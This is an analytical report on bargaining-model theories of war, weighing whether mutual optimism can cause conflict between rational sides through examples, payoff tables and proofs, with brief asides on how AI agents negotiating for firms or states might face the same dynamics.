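The assumption that settlement terms do not depend on the sides' behavior excludes wars that result from posturing. Fey and Ramsay give an example in which both sides know everything, and each would win a war with probability 1/2, at a cost c below 1/2. If both negotiate, they split a prize worth 1. If only one stands firm, it takes the whole prize, and if both stand firm, they fight. Each side does better by standing firm whatever its rival does, because it gets 1 instead of 1/2 if the rival negotiates and 1/2 − c instead of 0 if the rival stands firm. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both sides fight even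 though neither is optimistic or uninformed.

But the theorem depends heavily on this assumption. Slantchev and Tarar show that even a small reward for standing firm can make war possible again. In the example with a strong or weak side 2, suppose that side 1 gets 0.54 instead of 0.5 when it stands firm and a weak side 2 gives way. Standing firm is now worth 0.9 × 0.54 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.506, slightly more than settling. Side 1 therefore stands firm, and war follows whenever side 2 is strong. If side 1 had put the chance that side 2 was strong at 20% instead of 10%, standing firm would have been worth only 0.472 and side 1 would have settled, so whether war can occur now depends on its optimism.

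AI agents that act for companies could satisfy these assumptions by design. For example, two companies could sign a contract that lets either company's agent send a dispute to binding arbitration, and that allows the agents to take costlier steps against each other only if both waive that right. The theorem implies that mutual optimism will never lead rational agents with a common prior to both waive it, even if they don't exchange forecasts or trust each other's reports. But the arbitrator's ruling must not depend on which agent applied, and the side that would rather have fought must comply with it. A court can usually enforce such a ruling against a company, but nobody can reliably enforce one against a powerful government.

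### The hotline on the eve of war

Fey and Ramsay also explain their result informally. Suppose two countries have a hotline, and it is common knowledge that they are about to fight. Fey and Ramsay argue that at least one country will always want to call the other with a proposal that the other will accept. Their definition of mutual optimism requires both sides to prefer war just before it starts, after each has learned what it can from the other's behavior. If one side would rather make the call and war still happens, something other than mutual optimism must have caused it.

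They use this test to explain why many models with private information do produce wars. In a typical one, side 1 makes a single offer, and war follows if side 2 refuses. With the numbers above, a weak side 2 would accept a share of 0.2 and a strong one would insist on 0.6. Side 1 thinks that side 2 is probably weak, so it offers 0.2, and a strong side 2 refuses. Side 1 can now tell that side 2 is strong and expects only 0.2 from war. It would rather offer 0.6 and keep 0.4, but the rules of the game don't allow a second offer.

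Fey and Ramsay attribute such a war to side 1's commitment to its first offer, and they doubt that governments commit themselves in this way. They also cite a model by Bahar Leventoglu and Ahmer Tarar in which side 1 no longer has all the bargaining power. If the players are patient enough, that model has reasonable equilibria in which side 1 does not take this risk.

The hotline argument goes slightly further than the theorem. The theorem shows that at least one side would choose the settlement if it could secure it, but the other side's agreement is an assumption of the model. In the earlier example with an even split, a strong side 2 would get half of the prize by settling but expects 0.6 from war, so it would have no reason to accept that proposal by telephone. Slantchev and Tarar base their reply on this point, objecting that a side would never need to offer a concession if it could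 always prevent war by calling.

### The explanations that remain

Fey and Ramsay list several explanations for war between rational governments that the theorem leaves open. One is a commitment problem. A country that is losing ground to a rival may attack while it still has good odds, because the rival cannot bind itself to honor today's terms once it is stronger. This can happen even if both agree exactly on the odds, now and later. An indivisible prize can also prevent a settlement without any disagreement about who would win. Private information can also cause war, as when side 1 risks a low offer.

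Fey and Ramsay suggest that historians should reconsider the First World War in light of this result. In one account, German leaders were confident of beating France and Russia. Another account points to a commitment problem, citing the German general Moltke, who argued for a preventive war while Germany "could still emerge fairly well from the struggle", since Russia would soon be stronger. If the evidence supports both, Fey and Ramsay would favor the commitment problem because, unlike mutual optimism, it is consistent with rational leaders. This rule is sensible only if the leaders were rational. Blainey attributes much of the optimism to error, so the theorem is not evidence against his account.

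Fey and Ramsay concluded in 2007 that mutual optimism is not a coherent explanation of war between rational governments, but their later statements are more cautious. In *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019), they allow that optimism on both sides may, together with other factors, lead to war. Ramsay's review *Information, Uncertainty, and War* (2017) still names uncertainty as one of the two major causes of costly conflict in the bargaining model, alongside commitment problems.

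Fey and Ramsay (2016), in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, describe how uncertainty can have this effect when both sides have private information and bargain over the terms. If a side is somewhat stronger than its rival might suppose, it has reason to show this by demanding more, and the rival is more likely to refuse a higher demand. This incentive can exist even if neither side thinks it would probably win. In one of their examples, war can occur even though every type of the country making the demand would expect to lose more by fighting than it could gain.

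## The case that mutual optimism can cause war through bargaining

Fey and Ramsay argued in 2007 that mutual optimism cannot cause war, using a model in which neither side can make demands. Slantchev and Tarar base their reply on such demands. In their account, optimism leads one side to offer too little and the other to refuse, even though some division of the prize would have left both better off than fighting.

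### A demand worth the risk of war

Slantchev and Tarar use the simplest standard model of crisis bargaining. Two sides dispute a prize worth 1, and side 2 would rather fight than keep its present share. A strong side 2 would win with probability ph, and a weak one with a lower probability pw. Only side 2 knows whether it is strong, and side 1 puts the probability that it is at q. Side 1 makes a single offer. If side 2 refuses, they fight, at a cost of c1 to side 1 and c2 to side 2.

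A strong side 2 expects ph − c2 from war and accepts any share at least that large, while a weak one accepts pw − c2 or more. Side 1 therefore needs to consider only two offers, ph − c2 and pw − c2. With any other offer, side 1 either concedes more than it needs to or fights a weak side 2 that would have accepted a slightly better offer.

- The safe offer is ph − c2. Side 2 accepts it whether it is strong or weak, and side 1 keeps 1 − ph + c2.
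- The low offer is pw − c2. A weak side 2 accepts it, and side 1 keeps ph − pw more than the safe offer would have left it. A strong side 2 fights, and side 1 gets 1 − ph − c1, which is c1 + c2 less than the safe offer would have left it.

On average, side 1 does better with the low offer if (1 − q)(ph − pw) is greater than q(c1 + c2). Solving for q gives the condition q < k, where

k = (ph − pw) / (ph − pw + c1 + c2).

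Political scientists call this the risk-return trade-off, because side 1 accepts some risk of war in return for better terms if peace holds.

Suppose that ph is 3/4, pw is 1/4 and war costs each side 0.1. Then k is 0.5/0.7, or 5/7 (about 0.71), and side 1 chooses between these two offers:

| Offer to side 2 | Side 1's payoff if side 2 is weak | Side 1's payoff if side 2 is strong | Average if q = 0.3 | Average if q = 0.65 | Average if q = 0.8 |
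|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (low) | 0.85 | 0.15 (war) | 0.64 | 0.395 | 0.29 |
| 0.65 (safe) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Side 1 gambles even at q = 0.65, when it thinks side 2 is probably strong, because it gains 0.5 if the gamble succeeds and loses only 0.2 if it fails. If side 2 is strong, it refuses the offer of 0.15 and fights, since it expects 0.65 from war. Reducing each side's cost of war makes side 1 more willing to gamble. At a cost of 0.02 each, k rises to about 0.93.

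Slantchev and Tarar call side 1 optimistic when q is below k, and call side 2 optimistic when side 2 is strong. Under these definitions, war happens if and only if both sides are optimistic. A pessimistic side 1 makes the safe offer, and a weak side 2 accepts whatever side 1 offers.

Side 1 knows that only a strong side 2 will refuse a low offer, and it has already taken into account what it would lose by fighting one. It is therefore not repeating the mistake of the naive dice players, who forgot what their opponent's acceptance implied. In the 2007 model, side 1 gains nothing by standing firm against a weak side 2, so, as Slantchev and Tarar point out, its belief about which kind it faces does not affect the calculation. Here a low offer to a weak side 2 gains side 1 an extra 0.5, so the chance that side 2 is weak matters a great deal.

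Aumann's theorem still holds in this model. Once side 2 has refused, both sides know that it is strong and put its chance of victory at 3/4. They agree on the odds before the fighting starts, but side 1 has learned them too late to change its offer. Slantchev and Tarar conclude that the theorem "evidently has no implications for the mutual optimism explanation of war". This slightly overstates the case, because if side 2 could prove its strength before side 1 made its offer, side 1 would offer a strong side 2 0.65 and they would not fight.

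Fey and Ramsay had objected to models of this kind, arguing that one side's refusal is enough to start the war and that the proposer's gamble is a different explanation from mutual optimism. Slantchev and Tarar answer that either side could still prevent war, since side 2 could accept any offer and side 1 could offer slightly more than 0.65. They also deny that the gamble is a rival explanation. Optimism is only a set of beliefs, so an explanation of war must include what those beliefs lead each side to do. An optimistic side may make a low offer, arm too lightly to make a strong rival back down, or take dangerous steps to prove its strength.

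### Optimism after a refusal

Slantchev and Tarar also answer Fey and Ramsay's objection that side 1 is no longer optimistic once side 2 has refused its offer. They reply that one refusal removes side 1's uncertainty about side 2's strength only because the model allows just two possible strengths.

They add a moderate side 2 that would win with probability 1/2. With costs of 0.1 each, side 2 now accepts 0.15 if it is weak, 0.40 if it is moderate and 0.65 if it is strong. Suppose side 1 considers all three equally likely. Offering 0.15 is worth about 0.47 to side 1 on average, against 0.45 for offering 0.40 and 0.35 for offering 0.65, so side 1 offers 0.15. If side 2 refuses, side 1 knows only that side 2 is moderate or strong. If side 1 could make a second offer, it would offer 0.40, which is now worth 0.375 on average, against 0.35 for offering 0.65. A strong side 2 would refuse again and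 fight.

The example shows that side 1 may not want to make the offer that would guarantee peace, even just before a war. But the two sides are mutually optimistic only under a loose definition. After the refusal, side 1 puts its own chance of winning at 0.375 and a strong side 2 puts its own at 0.75. These sum to 1.125, which is below the 1.2 above which no settlement could satisfy both. The sum would exceed 1.2 after a refusal if side 1 had initially put the chance of a strong rival below 1/12. The example also requires that side 2 not expect the second offer, since a weak side 2 would otherwise refuse 0.15 and wait for 0.40.

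Slantchev and Tarar accept that enough refusals would remove side 1's optimism. But they ask how that optimism could fall without refusals, because a refusal is informative only if it risks war.

### Whether either side can impose peace

Their main objection to the 2007 model is that it lets one side impose peace on a rival that would rather fight. They show this with an example in which both sides have complete information. Each side would win a war with probability 1/2 at a cost of 1/4, so war is worth 1/4 to each. The settlement gives side 1 a share of 4/5 and side 2 only 1/5. Side 2 prefers war, but in the 2007 model side 1 can impose the settlement by choosing it. In the standard bargaining model, side 1 would have to raise side 2's share to 1/4 to keep the peace.

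To study how a hotline would affect a negotiation, Slantchev and Tarar design a game with no last round. In each round, side 1 makes an offer and side 2 accepts or refuses it. After a refusal, side 1 decides whether to fight or keep talking, and the current division stays in place while they talk.

Suppose side 2 now holds 0.1 of the prize. Even a weak side 2 expects 0.15 from war, so in the earlier model side 1 would have to offer at least that much. In the hotline game, side 1 can keep its 0.9 forever by continuing to talk. That is better for it than any war or concession, so it never fights or concedes. Side 2 gets 0.1 whether it accepts that share or keeps refusing, even if it is strong and expects 0.65 from war.

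Side 2's threats have no force in this game because side 1 can always prevent side 2 from carrying them out. Refusing also carries no risk, so a weak side 2 can refuse as freely as a strong one, and a refusal never changes side 1's estimate. Slantchev and Tarar remark that in such a world the United States could have defeated the insurgents in Iraq by declining to fight them.

The charge is fair against the 2007 model, but the hotline game is a harsh reading of Fey and Ramsay's informal argument. They imagined a call with a proposal the rival would accept, whereas this game lets side 1 hold off an attack without proposing anything acceptable. A fairer game would let side 1 keep improving its offers while side 2 remains free to fight. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, reviews models in which the sides keep bargaining during a war. If side 1 is unsure only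 how much side 2 minds the costs of fighting, a rapid series of offers brings peace almost at once, on terms that favor side 2. If side 1 is unsure how strong side 2 is, the war lasts for some time however quickly the offers come, because side 1 would lose by giving generous terms to a weak side 2. AI agents could exchange thousands of offers in the time diplomats need for one, but these results suggest that speed alone would not settle a dispute about relative strength.

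Slantchev and Tarar also argue that the two sides have different reasons to mislead each other in a crisis than in a bet. A bettor with good information wants to look badly informed, so that the other party will accept, and a bettor with poor information stays out. An offer to bet is therefore good evidence of private information. In a crisis, both strong and weak sides want to look strong, because they would rather get good terms than fight, so a show of readiness for war could come from either. This makes it much harder to infer that the other side has favorable private information, the inference that stops a bet, at least until one side does something too dangerous for a weak side to copy.

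### Whether the optimism is mutual

In the basic model, only side 2 has private information. Fey and Ramsay replied in 2011 that this makes mutual optimism impossible, because side 2 knows the true odds and so cannot be optimistic about them. They think the model shows at most what happens when one side is optimistic.

This objection is partly about the meaning of a word. When two leaders both expect victory, one of them may be right. They cannot reach a settlement if their estimates of their own chances of winning sum to more than 1 plus the costs of war, whichever of them is mistaken. At q = 0.3, side 1 puts its chance of winning at 0.6 and a strong side 2 puts its own at 0.75. The sum is 1.35, which is above the threshold of 1.2 even though side 2's estimate is exactly right.

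Fey and Ramsay have a better case against the definition of optimism. Slantchev and Tarar call side 1 optimistic when q is below k, but k is also the point below which side 1 makes the low offer. Their claim that war occurs if and only if both sides are optimistic is therefore true by definition. A definition that does not refer to side 1's offer gives a weaker result. In this model, estimates that rule out a settlement always lead to war, but war can also happen without them. With the numbers above, the estimates of side 1 and a strong side 2 rule out a settlement when they sum to more than 1.2, which happens only if q is below 0.6. Between 0.6 and 5/7, side 1 still makes the low offer and a strong side 2 still fights, although there are settlements that both prefer to war. At q = 0.65, side 1 expects 0.325 from war and a strong side 2 expects 0.65, so both would prefer a split of 0.33 and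 0.67. The same pattern holds for other strengths and costs.

In 2016, Fey and Ramsay added that once side 1 is making low offers, war becomes less likely as side 1 grows more optimistic. War then breaks out whenever side 2 is strong, which has probability q, so lowering q from 0.7 to 0.1 cuts the chance of war from 70% to 10%. This damages the traditional account less than it may seem to, because with a common prior, side 1 can be more confident only if strong rivals really are rarer. Against a rival that is strong, greater confidence either makes no difference or turns peace into war. Unfounded confidence is worse, because if side 1 put q at 0.3 when the true figure was 0.8, it would make the low offer and end up at war 80% of the time.

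In the 2016 paper, Fey and Ramsay also consider a case where side 2 is slightly uncertain too, because there is a small chance that side 1 is a little stronger than usual. The stronger side 1 demands more, as in their other examples. If a weak side 2 always gave in to the higher demand, an ordinary side 1 would make it too, so a weak side 2 must sometimes refuse and fight, whereas before only a strong one did. But they find that the chance of a weak side 2 fighting shrinks to zero as its uncertainty does, so the original gamble barely changes.

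Their answer refutes the claim that mutual optimism and war always go together, but leaves largely intact the claim that optimism can cause war. Debs makes a related objection to their standard of proof. No accepted cause of war, including commitment problems, is both necessary and sufficient for war, so Debs counts a factor as a cause if it makes war more likely.

### When readiness to fight reveals little

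Debs, in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, argues that both sides can stay optimistic even after each has seen that the other is ready to fight, because countries attack for more than one reason. A country may have favorable intelligence about the balance of power, or it may have high resolve, meaning that it cares enough about the dispute to fight even if it will probably lose. A rival that sees only the attack cannot tell which reason prompted it.

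In the earlier example of the two armies, two sides with good troops began with estimates of 0.7 and 0.6, and both lowered them to 0.5 because only a side with good troops was ready to fight. Suppose instead that half of the sides with poor troops would also attack, out of resolve. The chance that an attacker has good troops is then only 2/3, so side 1 lowers its estimate to about 0.63 and side 2 to about 0.57. The estimates still sum to 1.2, even though both sides have drawn every conclusion the evidence supports. Aumann's theorem does not apply, because an attack does not reveal the estimate behind it.

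Fey and Ramsay's theorem for wars that require both sides' consent still holds when a side is highly resolved, because high resolve means a low cost of fighting and the theorem applies to any cost above zero. Debs's argument therefore matters for wars that one side can start alone or that follow a refused demand.

Debs applies the argument to July 1914, when Russia's general mobilization pleased both its French allies and its German enemies. In this account, Russian officials had little confidence in victory but preferred war out of resolve. French and German leaders welcomed their enemies' decisions because these seemed to justify their own offensive plans. Public forecasts of a quick victory revealed little about what leaders expected, since it is easier to rally troops with confidence than with talk of sacrifice. The case is a better example of how hard it is to read a rival's motives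 than of mutual optimism. If Russia's leaders expected to do badly, Russia and Germany were not both optimistic, and leaders can welcome an excuse for war without expecting to win.

Debs later extended the argument to a war with two rounds of bargaining, in which the first battle may be indecisive. A strong country makes a harsh offer, hoping its rival will collapse at once. The weaker country refuses, hoping to survive the first battle and then get better terms from an enemy that tires of the war. Both sides can be optimistic even if they agree about who has the larger forces, because each hopes for a different weakness in the other. Debs's main case is the Pacific War of 1941–1945.

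An AI agent's readiness to fight would be similarly ambiguous if its rival did not know how much the agent's government or company cared about the outcome. The agent could remove the ambiguity by reporting its forecast of the odds separately from any demand, if the rival could trust the forecast.

### Optimism from an error in reasoning

Slantchev, Tarar and Debs all try to explain war between rational sides. *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (2019) instead attributes excessive optimism to an error in reasoning. Its players know how often they would face each kind of rival and how often they would win on average, but ignore the connection between the two. The paper treats this as cursed reasoning, in which people fail to see how a rival's actions depend on the rival's private information.

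In its simplest example, two countries each have either some resources or none, with equal probability, and know only their own. They keep what they have if they stay at peace, but in a war the winner takes everything, less a cost, and the loser gets nothing. Suppose a rich country has resources worth 1, the cost is 0.05, and a rich country beats a poor one with probability 0.9, while two equal countries have even odds.

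A rich country that reasons correctly considers each possible rival separately. It has a 0.5 chance of winning 1.95 against a rich rival and a 0.9 chance of winning 0.95 against a poor one. War is worth about 0.92 on average, so it prefers to keep the 1 it has. A rich country that makes the error multiplies its average chance of winning, 0.7, by the average prize, 1.45. It values war at 1.015 and prefers to fight, because it overlooks that the larger prize comes with worse odds. Two such countries would together expect 2.03 from a war that leaves the winner with 1.95 and the loser with nothing.

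The paper proves that this error always makes a side overestimate the value of war if stronger rivals are both harder to beat and more rewarding to defeat. In the bargaining models above, the prize is worth 1 whoever the rival is, so the error would make no difference. The result does not contradict Fey and Ramsay, who assume that the sides draw the correct inferences. It is closest to Blainey's theory, except that the mistake is a gap in reasoning rather than a national mood. The main model covers only what each side expects from war, not whether higher expectations lead to an attack or to a failed negotiation.

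This error could be built into a planning system that estimates the chance of victory in one module and the gains from victory in another, then multiplies the two averages. The system would overvalue war against any rival whose wealth also paid for its army.

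## The case that optimism matters little when either side can attack alone

A government can usually start a war without its rival's consent. Fey and Ramsay studied this case in 2011, partly in answer to Slantchev and Tarar, and returned to it in 2019. Peace in this case requires both sides to hold back, so each has to consider what it can learn from its rival's restraint, and what it learns tends to make war more likely.

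### What a rival's restraint reveals

A side's choice whether to attack matters only if its rival holds back, because war follows anyway if the rival attacks. Fey and Ramsay therefore argue that a side should judge an attack by its chances against rivals that hold back, which are usually the weaker ones. A careful bidder at an auction reasons similarly, since a bid wins only if everyone else thought the item was worth less.

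In the earlier example of the two armies, suppose that peace gives sides 1 and 2 shares of 0.55 and 0.45 of the prize and that war costs each 0.1. When war needed both sides' consent, side 1 with good troops lowered its estimate of victory from 0.7 to 0.5. If either side can attack alone, a rival with good troops attacks, so a rival that holds back must have poor troops. Side 1 with good troops therefore raises its estimate from 0.7 to 0.9 and attacks. Side 2 with good troops raises its estimate from 0.6 to 0.7 and also attacks. Peace survives only if both sides have poor troops. In two of the three states with war, only one side had reason to be optimistic.

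### The dice game without consent

Fey and Ramsay use their dice game only for contests that both players accept. This report changes the game so that either player can force a contest, but keeps their payoffs (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a tie or no contest) and their cost c of less than 1/6 per player. The table gives the value of forcing a contest, before subtracting the cost, against a rival who would otherwise have held back.

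| Own number | Rival holds back with any number | Rival holds back with 1, 2 or 3 | Rival holds back with 1 or 2 | Rival holds back only with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5/6 | −2/3 | −1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1/2 | 0 | +1/2 | +1 |
| 3 | −1/6 | +2/3 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 | +1/6 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Naive players with a 4, 5 or 6 force a contest. Players with a 3 can then work out that a rival who holds back has at most a 3, so they can only win or tie by forcing a contest. Once players with a 3 also fight, the same reasoning applies to players with a 2, and only a player with a 1 has nothing to gain by fighting.

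The same conclusion holds in every pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning one in which each number leads to a definite choice:

1. Suppose peace sometimes occurs. Let m be the highest number with which either player holds back, and suppose Alice holds back with it.
2. When Alice has m, she cannot lose to a Bob who holds back. If Bob also held back with some lower number, she would win at least a sixth of these contests and tie the rest. Since c is below 1/6, she would force the contest. Bob must therefore hold back only with m.
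3. Bob now holds back with m too, so the same argument shows that Alice holds back only with m.
4. If m were above 1, a player with a 1 would be forcing a contest that they were sure to lose against any rival who held back. That player would do better to hold back, so m must be 1.

Peace is therefore possible only when both dice show 1, so the probability of a contest is at least 35/36. That probability can also be 1, because if both players always force a contest, neither can change the outcome alone.

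When either side can attack alone, careful reasoning raises the frequency of contests from three-quarters to at least 35/36, whereas under mutual consent it reduced the frequency from a quarter to zero. Both players have a number that looks worth fighting with (a 4, 5 or 6) in only nine of the 35 combinations that lead to a contest. Only one player does in 18 of them, and neither does in the other eight. The players would gain by signing a binding promise of peace before they rolled, since they lose c on average in each contest.

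### When peace disappears altogether

The last chance of peace in the dice game depends on ties. In *The Compromise Game*, Carrillo and Palfrey (2008) remove that chance by letting each player's private strength take any value in a continuous range. Either player can force a fight, which the stronger one always wins. If both retreat, they compromise, and each gets a payoff between those for losing and winning. Carrillo and Palfrey prove that compromise never occurs in equilibrium.

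The proof starts with the strongest type of each player that would retreat. The stronger of the two would beat practically every rival that retreats, so it would do better to fight. This argument rules out any range of strengths over which both players might retreat. The result holds whether the players move at the same time or in turn, whatever their attitude to risk, and even if their strengths are correlated.

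The result also holds for any payoffs that make victory better than compromise and compromise better than defeat, however small the gain from winning or large the loss from defeat. Suppose victory is worth 0.51, compromise 0.5 and defeat −10. The players still always fight, although before learning its own strength each would expect a large loss from fighting.

This extreme case requires a player to be very confident in its rival's reasoning. A player that forces a fight gains 0.01 if it wins and loses 10.5 if it does not. If even one in a thousand retreating rivals were stronger and had retreated by mistake, the fight would no longer be worthwhile. In Carrillo and Palfrey's experiments, with much milder payoffs, people compromised far more often than the theory predicts.

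Their theorem also assumes that the stronger side always wins. If a small advantage in strength only slightly improves the odds of winning, the gain from attacking a slightly weaker rival may not outweigh the losses from war.

### Optimists who keep the peace

Fey and Ramsay drop this assumption in their 2019 examples. Country 1 chooses whether to attack, and if it doesn't, country 2 then chooses whether to attack. If neither attacks, each country gets half of a prize worth 1. Each country has one of three equally likely types and knows only its own.

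In their first example, the types differ in how well they can use a new weapon, such as poison gas in the First World War. One type has gas to attack with, another has masks that protect against it, and the third has neither. The table gives a country's chance of winning.

| Country has | Against gas | Against masks | Against neither | Average over all rivals | Average over rivals that hold back | Choice |
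|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gas | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.6 | attacks |
| masks | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.5 | holds back |
| neither | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.5 | holds back |

If war reduces each side's payoff by less than 1/15, countries with gas or masks are optimistic based on their own information, and those with neither are not. The game has only one equilibrium, in which countries with gas attack and the others hold back.

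A country with masks is optimistic only because it has an advantage over a rival with gas. But a rival with gas would attack anyway, so a rival that doesn't attack has either masks or nothing. Against either, the country with masks has only an even chance of winning, which doesn't justify the losses from war. Two countries with masks are both optimistic but stay at peace, so mutual optimism is not sufficient for war here. It is not necessary either, because a country with gas attacks one that has neither gas nor masks and is pessimistic.

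The example also shows that better intelligence can lead to war. Fey and Ramsay point out that if both sides are optimistic and one of them then learns everything, war must follow. Suppose country 1 can now see what country 2 has, and country 2 knows this. Country 1 no longer uses its gas against a rival with masks, so country 2 can no longer infer from country 1's restraint that it has no gas. When country 2 has masks, it therefore again puts its chance of victory at 0.57 and attacks. War now occurs in seven of the nine combinations of types, up from five.

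### Pessimists who fight

In the second example, types A and B have no weakness, and type C has one that either of them can exploit.

| Country's type | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average over all rivals | Average if only C holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

If war costs each side 0.1, types A and B expect 0.45 from war and type C expects 0.3. All of them prefer the 0.5 they get from peace, so one equilibrium is peaceful.

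In another equilibrium, types A and B attack and only C holds back. If country 1 expects this of its rival, it takes restraint as a sign that the rival is the weak type, C. Types A and B expect 0.55 from war against type C, so they attack. The rival reasons in the same way. War breaks out with probability 8/9, even though no type of either country is optimistic. The same equilibrium exists for any cost between 0.05 and 0.15.

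This is good evidence that war between rational sides does not require optimism, but weaker evidence that such wars are likely. Every type does better in the peaceful equilibrium than in the violent one, where A and B get 0.45 on average and C gets about 0.33. If the sides could talk beforehand, both would prefer to agree on peace, and neither would gain by breaking the agreement. Two AI agents with a reliable communication channel should be able to reach such an agreement without revealing their strength.

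"Pessimistic" also refers only to a side's initial estimate. A country that attacks in this equilibrium expects to do better than it would under peace in the one case where its choice matters. A defender of the traditional account could reasonably call that optimism, although it comes from reasoning about the rival's plans rather than from favorable private information.

### What holds for every such model

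Fey and Ramsay prove two general results about unilateral war, both for pure strategies. As in their 2007 model, the terms of peace do not depend on what the sides do.

The first result is that every equilibrium carries some risk of war if and only if at least one side is optimistic in at least one state. If peace were certain, an optimistic side could do better by attacking. If neither side is ever optimistic, neither gains by breaking the peace, so a peaceful equilibrium exists.

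The other result is that mutual optimism is never necessary for war. Whenever an equilibrium includes wars, at least one of them occurs without it. The proof resembles the no-trade theorem:

1. Suppose that both sides were optimistic in every state with war. Take any group of states that side 1 cannot tell apart and that includes a war. On average over this group, side 1 expects more from war than from the settlement.
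2. In those states of the group where peace holds, war cannot be better on average, or side 1 would attack. War must therefore be better for side 1 on average in the remaining states, where war occurs.
3. The same is true of side 2. Averaged over all states with war, both sides would then gain by fighting, which is impossible because war leaves them with less in total than peace does.

Fey and Ramsay extend this result to sides that reason imperfectly by ignoring bad news, such as a ruler who would recognize imminent victory but never certain defeat. The scientists who notice gamma rays but not their absence make the same kind of mistake.

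In 2011, Fey and Ramsay illustrated the result with graduate students who share offices. Either student can turn on the light, so an observer will see many lit offices with two people inside, but also others with only one. The presence of both students therefore doesn't explain the light. They argue that war similarly needs only one optimistic side.

The analogy shows that the optimism need not be mutual, not that it is unimportant. By the first general result, one optimistic type is enough to keep peace from being certain. The theorem guarantees only that some wars occur without mutual optimism, so in a given model they could be rare.

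### Bargaining when both sides are uncertain

Fey and Ramsay conceded in 2011 that it "may be too strong" to assume that the settlement varies only with the state of the world. In their 2016 model, side 1 demands a share of the prize, and war follows if side 2 refuses. Unlike Slantchev and Tarar, they give both sides private information about their strength.

In a simple version, each side is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong side beats a weak one with probability 0.8, equal sides have even odds, and war costs each side 0.05. A strong side then estimates its chance of winning at 0.65, and a weak one at 0.35. In every equilibrium, a strong side 2 refuses whatever side 1 demands, even when side 1 is weak. In that case their estimates sum to exactly 1, so the sides fight even though their estimates are consistent. A weak side 1 is gambling that side 2 is weak too, which is the risk-return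 trade-off again.

In a richer version, each side's strength, s1 or s2, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Side 1 wins with probability 1/2 + (s1 − s2)/4, and war costs each side 0.1. On the sides' initial estimates, some settlement is better for both than war unless their strengths sum to more than 1.8, which happens in 2% of cases. Yet in the equilibrium that Fey and Ramsay find, side 1 demands 0.4 of the prize when it is weakest and about 0.83 when it is strongest, and their formula implies that side 2 refuses about 75% of the time.

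A looser definition counts the sides as mutually optimistic whenever their estimated chances of victory sum to more than 1. This definition fails in a different way, because sides that meet it can still settle. If side 1's strength is 0.95 and side 2's is 0.075, the estimates sum to slightly more than 1, but side 2 accepts the demand.

Fey and Ramsay also prove that bargaining of this kind can be completely peaceful only if side 1 demands the whole prize and side 2 always gives it up. Suppose instead that every type of side 1 made the same moderate demand and side 2 always accepted. Fey and Ramsay assume that if side 1 unexpectedly asked for a little more, side 2 would infer that side 1 was as strong as it could be, since the strongest type has the least to fear from a refusal. Side 2 would then accept, so every type of side 1 would ask for more and the moderate agreement would collapse.

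That assumption is standard in game theory, but if side 2 instead treated an unexpectedly high demand as a bluff and refused, side 1 might have no reason to make one. The designers of an AI agent could decide how it should interpret such demands, but this would deter a rival only if the rival believed the agent would refuse.

### How much depends on a fixed settlement

When the terms of peace are fixed, ignorance of the rival's strength is often not the main problem. If both players in the dice game could see both dice, the player with the higher number would still force a contest in 30 of the 36 combinations, so hidden information accounts for at most six contests. In the example with gas and masks, war would still occur in four of the nine combinations if both sides had full information, because an even split is too generous to the weaker country.

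Slantchev and Tarar agree that mutual optimism would not explain such wars. If one side expects a great deal from war and the rules do not let the other concede anything, the lack of concessions causes the war. This is a fair criticism of using fixed-settlement models to judge the role of optimism in diplomacy, where governments can usually offer something.

Fey and Ramsay solve the richer 2016 example only for a single demand under private information. The next table keeps the example's strengths, odds and costs and compares other terms. With a fixed even split, a side gains by attacking if its strength is more than 0.4 above the average strength of rivals that hold back. If each side attacks only when its strength exceeds 0.8, that average is 0.4, so neither has reason to change its plan. The probability of peace is then 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The table leaves out the equilibrium in which both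 sides always attack, which exists under any terms that need both sides to hold back.

| Terms of peace | Chance of war if each side knows only its own strength | Chance of war if both know both strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed even split | 36% | 36% |
| A fifth of the way from an even split to the true odds | 0% | 25% |
| Three-fifths of the way from an even split to the true odds | 0% | 0% |
| Whatever side 1 demands, with war if side 2 refuses | 75% | 0% |

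In this example, a split that adjusts modestly and automatically to strength is enough for peace. Letting side 1 make demands instead more than doubles the risk of war compared with the fixed split, because side 1 uses them to seek better terms from a rival whose strength it cannot see.

The effect of exchanging information depends on the terms. It prevents every war if side 1 can adjust its demand, but does not reduce the risk under a fixed even split. If the terms move a fifth of the way to the true odds, exchanging information creates a risk of war where there was none, because strong sides can now identify the weakest rivals. Exchanging forecasts could therefore be harmful if AI agents had little authority to change the terms afterward.

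No outsider can observe the sides' strengths and adjust the settlement to match, so the sides have to reveal them. *Mediation and Peace* finds that talks reduce the chance of conflict by letting the parties reveal their types and agree on transfers that reflect them. When the conflict is intense or the uncertainty large, a mediator can reduce this chance further by not passing on exactly what each party has disclosed.

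*Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) shows that, under fairly weak conditions, no bargaining game with voluntary agreements can remove the risk of war entirely. It also finds that uncertainty about strength is a much greater obstacle to peace than uncertainty about costs. Any procedure for preventing war must also allow for a side that uses what it learns in the talks to decide when to attack. Fey and Ramsay had raised this problem in *Mechanism Design Goes to War* (2008).

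### When AI agents would face fixed terms

Carrillo and Palfrey's examples suggest where fixed terms are most likely. In one, two companies either share a market or begin a costly race to develop a new product. In another, a plaintiff either accepts a set offer or goes to trial. An AI agent would face the same kind of choice if its company let it accept or reject standard terms but not change them. A military adviser would face it if a commander asked only whether to strike or wait, because the only peace under consideration would then be one that kept the present border.

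Speed could have the same effect. If two automated systems had seconds to decide whether to attack each other's networks, the people able to authorize a concession might not have time to act. A well-reasoned forecast would then be dangerous, as in the dice game, because each system would take the other's restraint as a sign of weakness.

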